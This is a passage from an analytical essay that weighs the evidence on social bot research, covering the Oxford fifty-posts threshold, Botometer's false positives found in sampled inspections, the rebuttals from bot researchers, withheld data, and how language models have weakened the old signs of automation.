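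Bradshaw and colleagues define amplifiers as accounts that deliberately try to increase the number of voices discussing a message or the attention it gets. These can be automated, semi-automated or "highly active human-curated accounts". The definition is reasonable, since people and software can both amplify a message. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* (2018), for instance, found both probable bots and very active people boosting a Mexican party's hashtags.

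Bradshaw and colleagues kept the threshold at fifty posts a day but renamed what was essentially the same group of accounts. For the 2016 election, they counted 4,165 amplifier accounts, while the memo had counted 4,160 highly automated accounts over the same nine days with the same hashtags.

Calling the accounts amplifiers instead of bots answers the objection about false positives, because a volunteer who retweets 60 messages a day by hand is an amplifier. However, the count of 4,165 then no longer estimates automation, since it would be the same whether software ran all of the accounts or none.

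Some findings still hold after this change. Bradshaw and colleagues report that the amplifiers posted about 15% of the links to professional news but about 27% of those to divisive and conspiracy sources. These figures help show who spread such material, whether or not software was involved.

But the researchers still sometimes used the older meaning. Bradshaw and colleagues ask how much junk news was "organically shared by humans" and how much was amplified, as if the amplifiers included no humans. In their conclusion, they attribute the amplifiers' traffic to "high levels of automation". The Oxford Internet Institute's FAQs likewise include very active people in the definition, but then defend the threshold on the grounds that very few people exceed it, which is no defence if those people count as amplifiers.

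The word "deliberately" is also a problem, because an account's purpose can't be inferred from how much it posts. Someone who writes 60 original comments a day on an election would exceed the threshold without boosting anyone else's message. The share of an account's posts that are retweets, or that repeat the same text, would be a better guide to amplification.

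## Gallwitz and Kreil's wider case against social bot research

Gallwitz and Kreil don't think a better detection method would have made the Oxford studies sound. In a June 2019 newspaper opinion piece, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, they argued that there was no evidence that social bots exist. They posted a preprint called *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research* in March 2021, and Gallwitz gave a talk under the same title that year. In the talk's abstract, he calls the field's methods pseudoscientific, accuses researchers of withholding raw data to hide their failure, and writes that the supposed bots are almost all normal people.

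Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) present the detailed evidence in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. Botometer, a machine-learning tool from Indiana University, scores how bot-like a Twitter account is. Its accuracy matters for the fifty-posts rule because the Oxford Internet Institute defends the rule partly by saying that machine learning produces similar numbers of false positives.

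### How Botometer scores an account

Botometer is trained on accounts that people have labelled as bot or human. According to *Botometer 101*, a tutorial by the tool's developers (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), the program fetches an account's 200 latest tweets and tweets that mention it, and converts them and the profile into more than 1,000 numbers, such as the account's age and how many adjectives it uses. Each of many rules derived from the labelled accounts then classifies the account as "bot" or "human". The combined results give a score between 0 and 1, which the website shows on a scale of 0 to 5. Researchers who want to count bots have to choose a threshold, most often 0.5.

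In the developers' own tests, a randomly chosen bot would outscore a randomly chosen human about 99 times in 100, but those tests relied on the labelled collections, whose labels are questionable. Yang and colleagues concede that there is no agreed working definition of a social bot and that even experienced researchers struggle to classify many accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil add that the largest group of "bots" in the 2019 training data came from a study of spammy and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010, and that the study never claimed these accounts were automated.

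The choice of threshold can also reverse a finding. In the tutorial's demonstration, Yang and colleagues compared tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple shares. Likely bots sent a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets at a threshold of 0.5, but a smaller share at 0.7.

### The circularity argument

Gallwitz and Kreil see a basic flaw here. A classifier that makes as few errors as possible calls an account a bot only if

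p(Bot) × p(x | Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) × p(x | Human)

In this formula, x is all the data the classifier has about the account. The term p(x | Bot) is the probability that a bot would have that data, p(x | Human) is the probability that a human would, and p(Bot) is the share of bots among all accounts.

Suppose an account's behaviour is four times as common among bots as among people. The account counts as a bot if four times the share of bots among all accounts is greater than the share of people. If half of all accounts are bots, the comparison is 2 against 0.5, so the account counts as a bot. If only 15% are bots, it is 0.6 against 0.85, and the same account counts as human. The classifier therefore needs an assumed share of bots, which is the quantity these studies try to measure, and moving the threshold amounts to changing that assumption.

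According to Gallwitz and Kreil, Botometer's ordinary score assumes that roughly 50% of accounts are bots, while a second score, the "complete automation probability", assumes 15%. The 15% figure came from an earlier version of Botometer, whose results nobody had checked by hand.

The argument is correct for studies that just count the accounts above a threshold, unless bots and people hardly overlap in their behaviour. It doesn't rule out measuring the share of bots with an imperfect tool, because researchers can correct for known error rates. Suppose a tool flags 10% of accounts and catches 80% of bots. If it also wrongly flags 5% of people, the true share of bots is (10 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 6.7%. If it wrongly flags 10% of people, the true share is zero. The correction therefore depends on accurate error rates, which researchers can only get by inspecting accounts from the population they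 are studying.

The fifty-posts rule has a similar weakness when somebody reads its result as a count of bots. A threshold of 30 posts a day would have given a higher count and a threshold of 100 a lower one, and the tweet totals can't show which count is closest to the real number of bots.

### Who the flagged accounts belonged to

Gallwitz and Kreil first tested Botometer on accounts they knew belonged to people. In April 2018 it classed 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 the figure had fallen to 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added these accounts to the training data. That month it still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa, and it missed 60.7% of the bots listed by Botwiki, a catalogue of creative bots. Gallwitz and Kreil accept that hand-picked groups can't show how the tool performs in a real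 study, so they also inspected the kind of accounts such studies count.

In *Social Bots in Election Campaigns*, Keller and Klinger (2019) used Botometer on followers of seven German parties and reported that the share of social bots rose from 7.1% before the 2017 election campaign to 9.9% (about 83,000 accounts) during it. When Gallwitz and Kreil asked for examples, Keller named four accounts. All belonged to German businesses with no connection to politics, and Gallwitz and Kreil saw no automation in any of them.

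They then repeated the study in May 2019 with the 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once. At Keller and Klinger's unusually high threshold of 0.76, Botometer flagged 270,572 of them, or 51.8%. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them a sample of 109. They read the tweets and replies, looked for unusual timing and checked which programs had sent the posts. They found no social bots, and nothing they would call a bot in any meaningful sense. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, which was enough to give a new account a near-maximum score.

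Finding no bots in a sample of 109 flagged accounts doesn't establish that the full list contained none. If 2.7% of the flagged accounts had been bots, a sample of this size would have included at least one about 95% of the time. The result therefore makes a share above 2.7% unlikely, but the list could still have contained up to about 7,300 bots. Gallwitz and Kreil's "best guess" of zero is a fair but imprecise estimate.

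Gallwitz and Kreil didn't inspect the accounts below the threshold. They assume that Botometer does no worse than chance, and therefore that bots are no more common among those accounts than among the ones above it. On that assumption, at most about 14,000 of the 521,991 followers (2.7%) are bots, far below the 9.9% that Keller and Klinger reported.

Another difficulty is that the bots one would most expect among a party's followers are fake followers, bought to make the party look popular, and many of these hardly tweet. Reading an account's tweets also can't rule out that it is a bot if it has posted only one. One such account's only tweet asked Microsoft for help, which does sound human, but other cases may be less clear.

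The other difficulty is that the flagged share had jumped fivefold in 20 months, and bots can hardly have multiplied that quickly. Botometer had probably changed, and Yang and colleagues warn that scores from different versions are usually not comparable. The 109 accounts are therefore good evidence about Botometer in 2019 but weaker evidence about the accounts that Keller and Klinger counted in 2017.

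The second inspection avoids this problem because Dunn and colleagues shared the list of 197,971 supposed bots in their study of vaccine tweets from 2017 to 2019. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account, 132 in all, of which 11 no longer existed. Of the other 121, they judged 116 to be human-operated with no sign of automation. Among them were a paediatrician in California, a medical student in Rwanda and people who had retweeted an appeal for a sick golden retriever. The remaining five accounts, including a Dutch feed of research jobs, used some automation, but none spread criticism of vaccines. Even if those five and all 11 missing accounts were counted as bots, they would make up only 12% of the sample.

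Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two teams that checked Botometer's results in their own data. Poddar et al. studied opinions on vaccines during the pandemic, and He et al. studied the mask debate.

| Flagged accounts | Inspected | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| German party followers | 109 | 0 |
| Vaccine tweets, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Mask debate | 29 | 0 |
| Vaccine opinions in the pandemic | 68 | 1 |

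Across four checks by three teams, six of 327 accounts were automated. The samples differ too much for the total to serve as a general error rate, but each check found few automated accounts.

### Other tests of Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, reached a milder verdict. They ran Botometer daily for three months in 2019 on 4,134 accounts, made up of German and American politicians, obvious bots and accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled. They weighted the data so that 15% of accounts were bots. At Keller and Klinger's threshold, Botometer missed about 80% of all bots, and 59% of the accounts it flagged were bots. That share fell to 24% when the humans in the test were German politicians.

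These precision figures depend on the assumed 15%. The first result implies that Botometer wrongly flagged about 2.5% of people. If only 3% of accounts were bots, the same error rates would give a precision of about 20%. This helps explain why the inspections of real discussions found so few bots among the flagged accounts.

The scores were also unstable. During the three months, 27.2% of the newly collected bots and 7.4% of the German politicians crossed the threshold at least once. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser inspected 27 wrongly flagged politicians and found possible automation in one, who had linked her Facebook account to Twitter. They still consider Botometer useful as one step in an investigation if researchers check the results by hand.

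Beatson and colleagues compared Botometer with methods that, like Oxford's, take posting volume into account. They ran their two lists of suspicious #FBPE accounts through Botometer, which couldn't score accounts that Twitter had suspended. Only 31 of the 324 accounts from their checklist scored above 4.5 out of 5, as did 42 of the 290 from their manual search. Just one of the 31 checklist accounts had contributed more than one tweet to the #FBPE data. None of the checklist's 16 most suspicious accounts scored above 4.5, although half of them had contributed over 100 tweets each. Botometer and the checklist evidently picked out different kinds of account, but the comparison can't show which was right.

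These tests support half of the Oxford project's defence. Botometer does produce a great many false positives, so a more complex method is not automatically better. But Botometer often flags people who hardly tweet, a mistake the fifty-posts rule can't make. The rule might well flag some of the same people, though, because He and colleagues described many of the users wrongly flagged in the mask debate as hyperactive tweeters. None of these tests applied the rule to the same accounts, so they don't show which method makes fewer errors. Even if the rule did as well as Botometer, that would be a poor recommendation, because Botometer was wrong about nearly every account in these inspections.

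### Replies from bot researchers

In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues complain that unnamed critics cherry-pick small sets of accounts with high error rates and conclude that no detection tool is valid or that social bots don't exist. The complaint fits the lists of Nobel laureates and journalists in the 2019 opinion piece, but not the later samples, which Gallwitz and Kreil took at fixed intervals from full lists of flagged accounts.

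Cresci, Yang and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, answer Gallwitz and Kreil by name in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023, revised 2025). One of their objections is that Gallwitz and Kreil judged Botometer on a small set of public figures, whose accounts are often run by social media teams. This objection overlooks the two main inspections.

Cresci and colleagues make a better objection about definitions. They count any partly automated account as a bot, and they fault Gallwitz and Kreil for labelling automatic news feeds and accounts that cross-post through apps as human. They are right that an evaluator should use the detector's definition or make the difference clear. But the choice of definition changes little in the German sample. Gallwitz and Kreil mention eight accounts that had posted through Facebook, Instagram or game apps. If all eight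 were bots, the precision would still be only about 7%.

Cresci and colleagues also object to the claim that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed", because Gallwitz and Kreil tested only one tool, Botometer. Other detectors look for groups of accounts that act together, such as by retweeting at the same moments, and the evidence against Botometer doesn't apply to them. Cresci and colleagues add that platforms have removed malicious accounts that researchers had identified, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors about social bots in 2014 after earlier research. The objection is sound, because a few hundred false alarms from Botometer can't show that political bots don't exist.

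Yet Cresci and colleagues concede that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", that researchers disagree about how much bots contribute to disinformation, and that anyone using a detector should check some of its results by hand. The Oxford memo on the US election would not meet that last standard.

### Withheld data

In his 2020 statement, Gallwitz writes that social bot studies always appear without raw data and almost always without account names. Only Dunn and colleagues gave him and Kreil the relevant data from a peer-reviewed Botometer study. The German company Botswatch, which had blamed bots for 28% of tweets about a UN migration pact, refused to name any of them, citing data privacy.

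The Oxford Internet Institute, by contrast, states in its FAQs that the project publishes open-access replication data from all of its studies, but it doesn't list there what the project released for 2016. Howard and Kollanyi named several accounts in the Brexit note, which is at least one exception to Gallwitz's "almost always". To test the election memo, however, outsiders would need the identities of all 4,160 highly automated accounts and enough of their tweets to judge how they posted.

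A list of account numbers alone would be much less useful now than in 2016, because users have since deleted some accounts and the platform has suspended others. But the FAQs also mention an encrypted archive, kept so that researchers can revisit their findings. If it contains the 2016 tweets, the project could draw a random sample of the flagged accounts and publish its judgement on each.

Gallwitz goes further and suspects deliberate deception. He and Kreil write that they have the impression that most of the authors they contacted knew that many or all of the "bots" in their studies were human. They offer no documents or admissions to support this. Privacy rules and fear of embarrassment could also explain why researchers don't share their lists of bots. Whatever the motive, refusing to share them makes the findings harder to trust. Gallwitz and Kreil published the accounts they inspected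 with a comment on each, so others can dispute their labels.

### Twitter's complaint

Twitter criticised outside research on other grounds. In 2017 the Oxford Internet Institute published an analysis of more than seven million tweets from 1 to 11 November 2016, which suggested that polarising, sensational and false political news had circulated disproportionately in the states that decided the US election. BuzzFeed News reports that Twitter received the study before publication and responded that research on bots and misinformation through its search API was "almost always inaccurate and methodologically flawed".

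According to the Oxford Internet Institute, most of the project's work used the Streaming API, a different channel from the one Twitter named. Twitter also said that outsiders couldn't see its measures against bots, such as filters that hide spam from users. This is a fair warning about influence, because a tweet in the Oxford counts may have reached hardly anybody, but it has no bearing on whether the account that posted it was automated.

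Emilio Ferrara, one of Botometer's developers, told BuzzFeed News that his studies account for the filters by measuring engagement such as retweets. That defense is weaker for the Oxford memos, whose headline figures are counts of tweets sent. Kris Shaffer, a data scientist at the University of Mary Washington, objected that Twitter was asking the public to trust only Twitter. David Carroll of Parsons, a design school in New York, accepted that the company had reasons to keep its detection methods secret but pointed out that it also had a motive to discredit accurate outside research.

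### Since language models

Gallwitz did not believe in social bots, partly because of the state of the technology. He had developed dialogue systems himself, and in 2020 he called a meaningful political discussion with a chatbot far removed from reality. The first probing question usually exposed even the prize-winning chatbot Mitsuku, which had 350,000 lines of code written over 13 years. Programming a bot for a current controversy would take weeks, and by then the debate would be over.

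That was a reasonable description of the bots people could have deployed in 2016, but bots can now use language models to argue about the day's news and produce endless varied posts without anybody programming the topic. Cresci and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 on AI-powered social bots that evade existing detection models. Irony and sensible replies, the signs Gallwitz advised looking for, therefore no longer show that an author is human. His advice was sound for the accounts that he and Kreil inspected from the German and vaccine studies, which dated from before such models were widely available.

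None of this makes the 2016 counts more accurate, since nobody could have run those accounts with technology that didn't yet exist. The premise was also irrelevant to bots that only retweet. Gallwitz argued separately that these repetitive, high-volume accounts lose followers, and that Twitter's ranking probably discounts accounts without any. This is a good reason to doubt that such bots had much influence, but a weaker reason to doubt that they existed, because people also build things that don't work, and Howard and Kollanyi had named accounts that seemed to do nothing but retweet.

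Language models also make posting volume a weaker warning sign. First Draft argued for it on the assumption that running many quiet accounts costs much more than running a few busy ones. Software that can give each account its own style and opinions removes part of that extra cost, and a hundred accounts posting ten times a day would all stay below the Oxford threshold.

Outside researchers now find it harder to check such accounts. X ended their free data access in 2023, and Cresci and colleagues point out that this hampers the search for new bots much more than the bots' operators, who can run accounts directly through cheap or virtual phones. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request. TikTok, Meta and Google have set up programmes for this, but Cresci and colleagues describe them as much more limited than the old access,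 with opaque and strict application procedures.
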